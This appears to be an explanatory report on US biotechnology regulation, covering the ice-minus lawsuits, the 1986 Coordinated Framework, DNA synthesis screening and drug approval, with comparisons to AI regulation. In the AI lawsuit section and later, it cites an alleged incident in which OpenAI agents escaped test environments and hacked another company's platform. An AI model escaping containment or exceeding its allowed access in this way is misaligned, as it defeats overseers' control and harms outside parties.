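The argument failed at the first step for a company with no NIH funding, which could ask the NIH to review its plans but could also ignore the answer. Sirica therefore left these voluntary reviews out of the injunction. The foundation tried again to stop the reviews, and in June 1985 another federal judge, Aubrey Robinson, found "no legal grounds to compel NIH to regulate private firms", as the Pink Sheet reported. As a result, the plaintiffs could use the law to stop a university that had gone through federal review but not a company that had skipped it.

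Companies still faced local laws and the risk of negligence suits, as the appeals court noted, but no one could sue for negligence until harm had occurred.

Pesticide law closed the gap because it applied to the product, whoever had paid for the research. In 1983 McGarity and Bayer urged the EPA to build the expertise to assess genetically altered microbes, and in 1984 the agency issued an interim policy on small field tests of microbial pesticides. Frostban fell under the policy because its purpose was to displace unwanted bacteria. The government extended this product-based approach in its 1986 Coordinated Framework.

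AGS notified the EPA of its plans in November 1984. The agency replied that the company would need a permit and asked for more information. AGS applied in July 1985 and received the permit on 14 November. Rifkin's foundation challenged this approval too, but a federal court ruled in March 1986 that the approval complied with pesticide law (ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986)).

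### Trees on the roof

Before applying for the permit, AGS had injected its bacteria into trees on the roof of its headquarters without telling the EPA, which required notice of any outdoor test. Company officials said they had thought the bark would contain the bacteria. The EPA answered that microbes could leak out with the sap and that insects feeding on it could spread them (Synapse, *Frosty plants*, 2024).

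One of the trees developed a canker, a plant disease, and AGS did not mention it in its permit application. In March 1986 the EPA accused the company of knowingly falsifying the application. The agency suspended the permit until AGS repeated the tests indoors, and proposed fines of $20,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules*.

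The final penalty may have been smaller. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*, written about two years later, reports a $13,000 penalty, although Synapse gives the original figure. The article also dates the rooftop test to 1986, which must be wrong because the test came before the 1985 application.

Either fine was small for a company with investors, but the suspension was serious because AGS could not lawfully spray without the permit. The NIH could not have fined a company or suspended its permit. The head of the industry's main trade group called the punishment "very stiff" and advised other companies to call the EPA when in doubt.

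AGS had also met opposition in Monterey County, where it planned to spray a strawberry plot. It had not consulted local officials, and residents worried about their health. The county supervisors banned the test in February 1986 and extended the ban in March. AGS had to find another site and get the EPA's approval again. In February 1987, the Los Angeles Times reported that the agency was expected to give it (*EPA Expected Today to Again OK Altered Bacteria Test in State*).

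### Two trials in April 1987

The last legal challenge to the AGS trial failed on 23 April 1987, when a California judge found "no credible evidence" that the trial could do harm. That night, vandals broke into the plot in Brentwood, east of San Francisco, and pulled up most of the strawberry plants. AGS went ahead the next morning anyway. One of its scientists, wearing the protective suit and respirator that the state required, sprayed the plants while the EPA ran about 60 air pumps around the field to catch drifting bacteria. Five days later, Lindow planted potatoes coated with ice-minus near Tulelake, by the Oregon border.

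The science writer Yvonne Baskin, who watched both events, reports in *Testing The Future* (1987) that treated strawberry plants taken back to the laboratory survived temperatures several degrees lower than untreated ones could, and that no problems had appeared by the end of the test. AGS began a second trial that December.

The company hoped to sell Frostban by 1990, and some people in the industry had predicted a market of $900 million a year. But the company first had to test the bacteria on more crops, in larger fields and in other regions. Frostban never went on sale. The controversy may have contributed, but turning a good result on one small plot into a product that farmers would buy also required much more work.

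### How much the lawsuits delayed

The two trials took place within a week of each other, but different obstacles had held them up:

| | University of California | Advanced Genetic Sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Federal approval needed at first | NIH, because of its funding | EPA, under pesticide law |
| First approval | 1 June 1983 | 14 November 1985 |
| Main obstacle afterwards | Court injunction, May 1984 | County ban and suspended permit, early 1986 |
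| First authorised field trial | 29 April 1987 | 24 April 1987 |
| Time from approval to trial | Almost four years | About 17 months |

The view that the lawsuits were an overreaction that delayed harmless tests is largely right about the university. Lindow's trial took place almost three years after the date Sirica had blocked, and Baskin notes that almost everyone considered frost-preventing bacteria harmless. The view is less accurate about AGS. The foundation's lawsuits added to the uncertainty, but the company lost its first site by neglecting the county and its permit through its own misconduct. Federal agencies had also taken a long time to decide which of them was in charge.

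The wider effects of the dispute are harder to measure. While lawsuits held up the engineered strains, both Lindow and AGS tested similar bacteria made with older mutation methods, which were less precise but largely unregulated. Mycogen, another company, killed its engineered bacteria before spraying them, partly to avoid the controversy. An executive at Agracetus, a third company, said that more than a handful of companies had given up research on engineered microbes, though a quick survey by the trade association was inconclusive. Some analysts thought the dispute had scared off investors, while others blamed the stock market crash of October 1987.

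### Whether the risk assessment improved

Risk assessment did improve. In 1983 the RAC had dealt with the possible spread of the bacteria in one sentence. By November 1985, the EPA had data on how far the AGS strains would drift, whether they would outcompete natural bacteria outside the plot and whether they caused disease in plants. It required a 15-metre-wide strip of bare soil around the strawberries and sampling that could continue for more than a year.

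The lawsuit deserves some of the credit because it exposed how little the NIH had done. But the EPA was acting under a different law, and a congressional subcommittee had already criticised the NIH's reviews three months before Sirica's ruling. The RAC had also cut the university's test from six sites to one before anyone sued.

The fuller review agreed with the RAC that the test was safe, but it was still worth having. Fogleman (1987) points out in *Regulating Science* that nobody can completely assess the risks of a release until after it has happened. The EPA's predictions about drift and survival were specific enough for the samples from Brentwood to prove them wrong, whereas the RAC's sentence gave later reviewers little to check.

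Companies became more open as well. In March 1986 Monsanto published nearly all the data it had given the EPA about a microbe of its own, which it had earlier resisted doing. Crop Genetics International held town meetings near its proposed test sites and hired a panel of policy experts that included a former head of the EPA. The company's chief scientist said that AGS's experience had been "very sobering". AGS had mostly faced local opposition, so the courts were probably not the main reason companies became more open.

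The ice-minus trials fit well with the view that binding rules restrained companies, if the rule is the EPA permit requirement. The lawsuit forced a federal agency to meet its legal obligations, but only the permit requirement gave the government power over a private company.

### The 2026 lawsuit against AI companies

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's software agents escaped their test environments and hacked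 into another company's platform. The plaintiffs also cite executives' own warnings about the technology.

The California law that the AI plaintiffs rely on applies directly to businesses, so they don't need to find a federal approval to challenge. This avoids the gap that protected private companies in 1985. But the plaintiffs lose Rifkin's main advantage. He had only to show that an agency had skipped a required step, and the court could order the agency to take it without deciding whether the bacteria were dangerous. The AI plaintiffs must persuade a judge that the companies' conduct is itself unlawful. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they challenge five practices, including the development of superintelligence and the use of AI systems to improve AI.

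People seeking a court order to stop AI companies from building new models have stronger evidence of danger than Rifkin had, because they can point to actual incidents. When Rifkin sued, no engineered microbe had yet been released outdoors with official permission. But they are also asking for a much broader order. Sirica's order against the university delayed one small potato plot, and the university could proceed once the NIH completed a proper assessment. An order to stop building new models would halt much of the work of five large companies, and no agency has a permit process that would let them resume.

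Even if the AI suit fails to stop anything, it might reveal information. Rifkin's case exposed the NIH's files, which contained little about any company. If a judge lets the AI suit proceed, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal safety records, though the companies would probably ask the court to seal the most sensitive ones.

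## The 1986 Coordinated Framework and regulation by product

In the mid-1980s a company with a new engineered microbe could not be sure which agency it had to satisfy. The EPA and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) both claimed authority over some microbes meant for release outdoors, and the FDA and the RAC both claimed trials of human gene therapy, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*. Several companies had begun to bypass the RAC and take their plans straight to the agency that would regulate the finished product.

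The White House issued the Coordinated Framework in June 1986, dividing the regulation of biotechnology among existing agencies without asking Congress for a new law. The framework is still the basis of American biotechnology policy. It settled many of the arguments over who was in charge, but it left most privately funded laboratory research to voluntary review. Some of its criteria for deciding which organisms need review depend on how a company made them, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of judging the product.

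### Two premises and three agencies

In the spring of 1984, officials from several agencies began examining whether the laws that covered products of conventional breeding and fermentation would also work for products of gene splicing. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) concluded that they largely would. Existing laws could protect the public sooner than a new one, and engineered products were too varied for a single statute. Some microbes needed extra requirements, but the agencies could write those under powers they already had. The officials also wanted to avoid "impeding the growth of an infant industry".

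The other premise was that agencies should judge a product by its characteristics and use, not by how it was made. Pesticide law would therefore cover an engineered pesticide, as it already covered Frostban.

| Agency | Main responsibilities in 1986 |
|---|---|
| FDA | Drugs, medical devices, foods and food additives |
| EPA | Microbial pesticides, and many microbes with other industrial or environmental uses |
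| USDA | Plants, animals, animal vaccines, and organisms that might harm crops or livestock |

Where two agencies could claim jurisdiction, the framework usually named one as the lead. A committee of senior officials was to keep the agencies' definitions and scientific reviews consistent. But Hoffmann (1989) points out that the committee could only coordinate the agencies, not supervise them as a board the government had considered earlier would have done.

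### A drug, a soybean and a soil bacterium

A company that makes a hormone in E. coli deals mainly with the FDA. Under the 1986 plan, NIH review of the company's early laboratory work was voluntary if the company paid for that work itself, but the company needed the FDA's permission to test the drug on people and its approval to sell it. The FDA had a shorter process for copies of existing drugs made by the same techniques, but it decided to treat every recombinant drug as new because E. coli might leave toxins in the product or the engineered cells might be genetically unstable. This exception to regulation by product seems sensible, since the method could indicate possible defects in the product. A company that used a similar bacterium to make an enzyme for washing powder would deal with the EPA instead.

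An insect-resistant crop can involve all three agencies. A developer asked USDA to deregulate a soybean of this kind in 2026, as Bergeson (2026), in *APHIS Requests Comment on Petition to Deregulate Insect-Resistant Soybean*, reports. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) explains the current system, under which a soybean that makes its own insecticide would go through these reviews:

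1. **Field trials.** If the soybean meets USDA's definition of a regulated article, the company needs a permit to plant or move it. Some plants qualify for a simpler notification.
2. **Release from USDA's rules.** The company petitions for "nonregulated status" and has to show that the soybean is unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than its unmodified counterpart. If USDA finds that it is not a plant pest, the department must let it go.
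3. **The insecticide.** The EPA regulates the protective substance inside the plant as a pesticide, though it exempts some low-risk ones.
4. **Food safety.** The FDA invites the company to consult it about food made from the crop, but the consultation is voluntary.

"Plant pest risk" means only the chance of injuring or infecting plants. In August 2026 USDA deregulated an American chestnut that a New York state college had engineered to tolerate blight, a fungal disease (Bergeson 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). The legal test was whether the tree would be a worse plant pest than an ordinary chestnut, so USDA did not have to decide whether anyone should plant engineered trees in wild forests. USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which runs these reviews, has usually studied the wider environmental effects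 too, but it now maintains that it has no duty to do so for petitions.

The soil microbe is the hardest case. Suppose that a company alters a bacterium so that it supplies nitrogen to maize and farmers can use less fertiliser. The bacterium is not a drug, a plant or a pesticide. Under the 1986 plan its treatment depended on where its genes came from:

| Version of the bacterium | Treatment before release |
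|---|---|
| Contains a gene from a different genus | Notice to the EPA under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a law on chemicals; also a USDA permit if it contains plant pest DNA |
| Combines genes from one genus, with a disease-causing source | USDA review |
| Combines genes from one genus, with no disease-causing source | An informational report to the EPA |

A genus is a group of closely related species, so the plan used biological distance as a rough guide to novelty. A company could get a lighter review by using a gene from a closely related species. It could also add certain DNA "switches" from a distant species without triggering the stricter review, because they encode no protein and so add no new substance. But a switch can make a cell produce much more of something it already makes, so the reason for this exclusion was weaker than it looked. Edward Rogers, a lawyer on the panel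 published as *Enforcement of Regulations* (Rogers, Glass and colleagues, 1989), doubted that either the genus test or the distinction between pathogens and other microbes was practical.

### Products that fall between agencies

The framework's research chart labels contained laboratory work without federal funding "voluntary review." Shipments of plant pests and some other organisms still required USDA permits. Worker safety law also applied, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had decided that biotechnology needed no new rules. A company's laboratory was therefore in much the same position as under Part VI of the NIH Guidelines.

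A finished crop can also escape compulsory review. USDA's rules apply if the source of the new DNA, the plant that receives it or the vector is a plant pest, or if the department has reason to think the result is one. Many biologists put genes into plants with *Agrobacterium*, a soil microbe that causes tumours in plants and so counts as a pest. A developer who shoots the DNA in on tiny metal particles, or edits the plant's own genes, may avoid the rules. Developers can check whether a crop is covered through a USDA procedure called "Am I Regulated?" The EPA has no role if the crop makes no pesticide, and consultation with the FDA is optional.

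Newer inventions may be even harder to classify. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) describes cell-like systems, built partly from non-living components, that some rules may treat as chemicals and others as organisms.

### Is the product the right thing to regulate?

The best argument for regulating by product is that products with equal risks should be regulated equally. Plant breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations. If a breeder produced a tomato this way and a biologist made the same change by gene editing, the two tomatoes would be equally safe to eat. A law that covered only the edited tomato would miss any danger in the other and lead shoppers to think that gene editing itself was harmful. A 1987 report by the National Research Council supported the product approach. It found that recombinant organisms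 posed no unique risks and recommended judging an organism by its traits, its use and its ability to survive and pass on genes.

Later experience supports the same conclusion. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) reports that decades of reviews have revealed no materially different plant pest risks from engineered plants and microbes. This is good evidence about organisms like those USDA has reviewed, but weaker evidence about what developers would release without any review.

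Critics objected less to the principle than to the laws used to apply it. Fogleman argued in 1987 that Congress had written these laws for finished products rather than research, and that the resulting rules seemed to satisfy nobody. She wanted a single agency to regulate biotechnology research separately from products. The chemicals law shows the difficulty, since bacteria, unlike chemicals, may reproduce after a spill.

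Judging only the product is also difficult in practice. A regulator has to decide which products to review before it knows how risky they are, because the review is meant to find that out. The technique or the source of the DNA is easy to check at the start, which helps explain why a policy that was supposed to ignore technique kept relying on it, and why companies could design products to avoid the resulting rules.

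The overreaction reading is right that gene splicing alone is a poor guide to a product's danger. The commercial capture reading is right that the framework left gaps, especially in research, and that its plant pest test left out wider social questions, such as who would profit from a crop. But those gaps came from relying on old statutes. A new law could have regulated products by their traits and still covered private laboratories.

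### The revisions and the 2020 rule

The White House has revised the framework twice without changing the underlying laws. In 1992 it told agencies to exercise their discretion according to the risk of a release, not the technique used. The 2017 revision clarified which agency did what. When proposing it, the White House said it hoped to raise public confidence and prevent unnecessary barriers to innovation.

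USDA went further in May 2020 with the SECURE rule, its first complete rewrite of regulations dating from 1987. The rule exempted certain plants that breeders could have produced conventionally, and developers could decide for themselves whether a plant qualified. For other plants, USDA checked for a plausible plant pest risk before requiring permits. The agency reported that certain reviews took an average of about 41 days. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered and edited plants would now "escape any oversight", and a grain industry association feared that poor transparency would disrupt trade.

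The National Family Farm Coalition and other groups sued. On 2 December 2024, Judge James Donato of the federal district court for Northern California struck down the rule as arbitrary and capricious, as Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024) reported. The phrase usually means that an agency has not properly justified its decision. Donato rejected a separate claim that USDA had to use its powers over noxious weeds, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture*. He faulted how USDA made the rule but did not forbid regulation by product.

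The older regulations came back into force at once. Decisions that USDA had made under the 2020 rule stayed valid, but the department did not restart the petition process until 3 March 2025 (APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*). The older regulations depend largely on whether a developer used a plant pest (the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation*). So the United States, which made product-based regulation its official policy, has gone back to a test based partly on process.

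USDA is trying to change its rules for engineered organisms again. In May 2026 it asked the public whether it should keep those rules separate or move the organisms under its general plant pest regulations. The Weed Science Society of America's *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), a comment on the society's website, opposed the move unless the staff who run the general rules first develop a comparable scientific framework.

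A narrower proposal would exempt plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates, along with products similar to those USDA has already cleared. It went to the White House for review in June (Chemical Facility Security News, *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB*, 2026), but USDA had not published it by 3 August (Bergeson and Hutton, *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings*, 2026). Companies still use the old process, and in November USDA announced a new petition for an engineered maize (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026). The European Union, long known for strict rules on engineered crops, adopted a simpler approval process for gene-edited plants in June 2026 (Davies, *EU passes gene editing regulation*, 2026).

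### Regulating AI models or their uses

AI policy has a similar dispute. Some people want to regulate only uses of AI, such as hiring, lending or medical diagnosis, mostly through the agencies that already oversee those fields. They argue that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a related argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive models, objecting that it ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. Supporters of rules for models reply that a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it, and that often only the developer can fix it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both models and uses.

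In biotechnology, the process is gene splicing and the product is the organism. A trained AI model is more like the organism, because it has abilities that people can test. Rules based on what a model can do would therefore be product-based in the 1986 sense, so the Coordinated Framework does not favour regulating only the uses of AI.

A rule that applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing is closer to USDA's plant pest test. Officials can check how much computing was used before anyone knows what the model can do, but the amount is only a rough guide to danger. Developers may also be able to stay under the limit, for instance by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers.

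The parallel also fails because a general-purpose model has no main use that would determine which agency should review it. A soybean is a crop and a food, and the agencies responsible for each know what to look for. One AI model can advise patients, write software and help someone break into a computer network. If each agency examined only the use it knew, perhaps none would assess the model as a whole.

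USDA can also compare an engineered soybean with the ordinary soybeans farmers have grown for generations. The closest comparison for a new AI model is the previous model, which is a poor guide when the concern is abilities the previous model lacked.

The framework concentrated on products about to leave the laboratory, which was reasonable when most laboratory work used strains that could barely survive outside. But AI models can act on other people's computers before they go on sale. A law that applied only when a customer put a model to use would not have covered the escaped OpenAI agents described in the Public Citizen complaint, because they were still in testing.

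## What is still voluntary for private biology laboratories and DNA suppliers

The United States has only partly closed the gap that the NIH left in 1976. A private laboratory now needs government permission to handle the most dangerous known pathogens, and some cities inspect laboratories regardless of who funds them. But no federal law requires a privately funded laboratory to submit most other genetic engineering experiments for safety review. The largest companies that make DNA to order have checked orders for dangerous sequences for years without being legally required to. In November 2026, the government made such checks a condition of federal research funding.

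### Laws that reach a private laboratory

The NIH Guidelines are still in force. The NIH renamed them in 2013 to include synthetic DNA explicitly (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). They cover a company's experiment at a university that receives NIH money, but remain voluntary for a company that does the work in its own building without such money. The NIH began reviewing its biosafety rules in 2025, but no revision can make them mandatory for that company.

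Several other laws apply whoever pays:

| Law | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Select-agent rules | Anyone in the United States | Listed pathogens and toxins, and some of their DNA |
| Smallpox law of 2004 | Anyone in the United States | Making or acquiring the smallpox virus |
| Export controls | Exporters | Listed pathogens and related genetic material |
| Workplace safety law | Most private employers | Recognised dangers to staff, with no special rule for genetic engineering |
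| City and state laws | Laboratories in places that have them, such as Cambridge | Permits, inspections and waste |

The select-agent rules are the strictest of these for research. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that federal officials consider a severe threat, and anyone who makes, keeps, transfers or uses one needs authorisation. But the rules apply to a list of agents, so they offer little protection against an unlisted microbe that an experiment has made more dangerous. They also depend on people seeking authorisation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) mentions an illegal laboratory that federal agents discovered near Las Vegas.

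The smallpox law had a different fault in that it arguably covered vaccinia, the related virus used in smallpox vaccine. Congress had defined the smallpox virus as anything with more than 85% of its gene sequence, and set a penalty of 25 years to life in prison. DNA manufacturers worried that by filling an ordinary order they might unwittingly help someone commit a serious crime. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repealing the provision.

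### The 2025 order and the July 2026 policy

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It suspended federal money for experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous, which officials call dangerous gain-of-function research, and told agencies to address the risks of research done without federal funds. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, carries out the first part much more fully than the second.

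The policy bans federal funding for research that would, for example, help a pathogen spread or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must review borderline projects before an agency pays for them. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

The rules for privately funded work are much looser. A university that takes federal money for life sciences must look for dangerous gain-of-function research that someone else is paying for and report it to its main federal funder every year. The policy encourages the university to stop such work but does not order it to. The NIH Guidelines are stricter about such projects.

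The policy only "strongly encouraged" institutions with no federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and warned that not doing so might affect their eligibility for federal money later. That warning might worry a start-up hoping for a government grant, but would hardly trouble a company with enough private capital.

According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new statute. The interagency committee on recombinant DNA reached much the same conclusion in 1977. The footnote also leaves further action on privately funded research for a working group to explore later, although the president had raised the subject fourteen months earlier.

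### Trade secrets and the weapons inspections that never began

International law does not fill the gap either. The Biological Weapons Convention, on which the Asilomar organisers relied, still has no system for checking compliance (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*).

Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have made countries declare certain laboratories and factories, some of them commercial, and admit international inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

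American drug companies had opposed routine visits because an inspector who saw a company's production strains or learned how it grew them might pass valuable secrets to a competitor. The companies wanted inspections only where there was a specific suspicion. When the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced the rejection of the protocol, he cited the risk to confidential business information. He also cited risks to national security, including secrets about defences against biological weapons, and said the protocol would not give much confidence that countries were complying.

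Accounts of the talks usually treat the companies' objections as one of several causes of the failure, which seems right. The Bush administration would still have doubted that inspectors could detect cheating, even if every drug company had welcomed them. Other governments also disagreed with Washington about export controls. The chemical industry had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, so trade secrets did not make inspections impossible. But biology is harder to inspect because a laboratory can destroy a culture quickly and regrow it from a tiny sample. Chan and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting biological materials with nuclear fuel, which inspectors can measure and account for.

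### How DNA suppliers began to police themselves

A DNA synthesis company builds DNA from chemicals to match a sequence a customer sends. Itakura's team needed great skill to do this for the somatostatin gene in 1977, but today a laboratory can order a gene online. Biologists use such DNA to develop vaccines and drugs, but someone can also use it to obtain part of a dangerous pathogen without access to the pathogen itself. In 2002, scientists in New York made infectious poliovirus starting from synthetic DNA, and one of them, Eckard Wimmer, said they meant it as a warning.

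Some suppliers were already cautious. Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was among the first to check its orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it helped test software that compared orders with the sequences of select agents. But in June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a harmless piece of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it sent to a house in London. The piece contained 78 of the genome's about 185,000 letters.

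That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium. They wanted to prevent misuse and to influence any regulation before a disaster led to a bad law, and they had the smallpox law in mind. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. A federal working group that began meeting in 2007 also preferred voluntary guidelines, because they would be easier to update than a law and would not need a regulator to run them. Fredrickson had made a similar case for the NIH Guidelines.

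In 2009 competition nearly produced a weaker standard. A group of German companies had drafted a code under which human experts would examine suspicious matches. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, instead proposed comparing orders automatically with a prepared list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. They dropped the idea within months, after critics called it less effective than what many companies were already doing. In November the two companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) with Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies.

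IGSC members agree to screen both the sequence and the customer. If software flags an order, a specialist decides whether the match is a real concern and whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence. Members include the large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke Biotech, though China has no national screening policy. Members together hold most of the world market, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. The consortium's screening is better evidence for the self-governance reading than the companies' record in the early 1980s, because screening costs money on every order and the consortium has lasted seventeen years.

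### Who stays outside, and how well screening works

The consortium cannot make anyone join. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on the premises, so no supplier sees the sequence.

Suppliers that screen orders are at a commercial disadvantage because competitors that skip screening can charge less, and the disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper. If a specialist's review of a flagged order costs $50, that is 5% of the price of a $1,000 order but half the price of a $100 one.

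Published tests have found that screening software does not catch everything and that some suppliers screen badly or not at all. In one test, researchers used AI tools to redesign hazardous proteins on a computer, and existing programs did not reliably recognise the results. The researchers told the people responsible for the software before publishing, and revised versions did much better, as Chan and colleagues recount. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites several tests in which a determined buyer could have obtained hazardous sequences from suppliers with poor or no screening. It concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not worked well enough.

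Willing companies can fix the first problem by updating their software, and the quick response to the AI study suggests that they do. They can do little about a competitor that has decided not to screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what Sentinel Bio, a funder in this field, hopes for by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants published information to leave a would-be attacker unsure which suppliers are careless. This is a good reason for some secrecy, but secrecy also makes it hard for the public to judge how well any one company is doing.

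### Screening becomes a funding condition

The US government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. In April 2024 the Biden administration told scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 Trump ordered a replacement within about three months. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

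The new policy will be fully in force in October 2027 and works like this:

1. **Testing the software.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the standards and checks that screening programs meet them.
2. **Certifying suppliers.** To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
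3. **Restricting purchases.** Anyone with federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. The new machines must refuse any job that an approved program has not cleared.
4. **Punishing violations.** An offender can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's breach can count against the whole institution.

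This is a much stronger funding condition than the NIH Guidelines of 1976, which left most of the checking to the scientists' own institutions. According to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in laboratories.

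Private companies can still buy DNA from any supplier, whether or not it screens orders. A supplier that sells to both private customers and those the policy covers may find it simpler to screen every order, so the policy could lead to more screening than it requires. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen. NTI, which is campaigning for a law, says a later administration could change the policy, since Congress did not enact it.

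### AI executives and DNA companies ask for a law

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, former security officials and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The chief executive of Twist Bioscience and the chair of the IGSC's board were among those who signed the open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise. The signatories want suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to check sequences and customers, and want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace a dangerous order that got through.

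The letter argues that people have understood the danger for decades and that AI makes it more urgent, but it calls the evidence about AI's present effect "genuinely mixed". Chan and colleagues describe a test in which the best model answered 43.8% of specialised virology questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working in their own fields. But in a trial with 153 novices, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory tasks. Newer models may help more. If AI spreads the necessary knowledge, controls on physical materials such as DNA will matter more.

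DNA suppliers that already screen would gain from a law, because their competitors would have to bear the same cost. In the 1970s, by contrast, companies benefited when the recombinant DNA bills failed. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly designed law could also favour large suppliers over small ones that find compliance harder. The AI executives were asking for rules on another industry, which would cost their own companies little, so their signatures are weak evidence of how they would respond to equally strict rules for AI models.

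Two main bills are before Congress. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen, and would check compliance through audits and realistic tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI is already looking to the next Congress and wants the sponsors to combine the two bills.

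State legislators in California and New York have proposed screening laws, and the European Union may act before Congress does. The European Commission's proposal of December 2025 would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain, which put genetic engineering under workplace safety law in 1978, has so far issued only voluntary guidance on DNA orders.

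## Drug approval as a constraint on biotechnology companies, and whether AI has an equivalent

A company needs no licence to sell most synthetic DNA in the United States. But the first companies to make money from gene splicing had drugs as their most valuable products, and since 1938 American law has barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA has reviewed evidence about it. Early biotechnology may therefore have looked self-governed only because an older law already controlled what it could sell. This explanation is largely right about the medicines that reached patients, but it does not account for the industry's record in the laboratory, which the FDA hardly supervised.

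### Humulin's route to the pharmacy

Genentech's first human insulin, made in August 1978, was only a trace. Eli Lilly had to turn this into Humulin, a drug that it could make by the ton and that the FDA would let it sell. A new drug goes through these stages:

1. **Permission to test on people.** The company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to object, and it can halt the trial later if people are in danger. A local ethics board must also agree.
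2. **Trials.** Phase 1 looks mainly for harm in a small group. Phase 2 looks for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit, and phase 3 tests the drug on more people, often against an existing treatment. In one Humulin trial, 121 of 243 patients switched from animal insulin. Their blood sugar control slipped slightly in the first month and then recovered, and after three months they needed the same daily dose as before, according to the FDA historian Junod (2007).
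3. **Manufacturing review.** The FDA examines how the company makes the drug. With Humulin, the main worry was that proteins or DNA from E. coli might remain in the insulin, or that viruses might infect the bacteria in the tanks.
4. **Application and decision.** Lilly applied on 14 May 1982, and the FDA approved Humulin on 28 October. Sol Sobel, who signed the letter, called it the most important document he ever signed, "except for my marriage license".
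5. **Later changes.** In 1986 Lilly switched to a simpler process that made insulin from a single larger protein instead of two separate chains. It obtained a new approval for the result.

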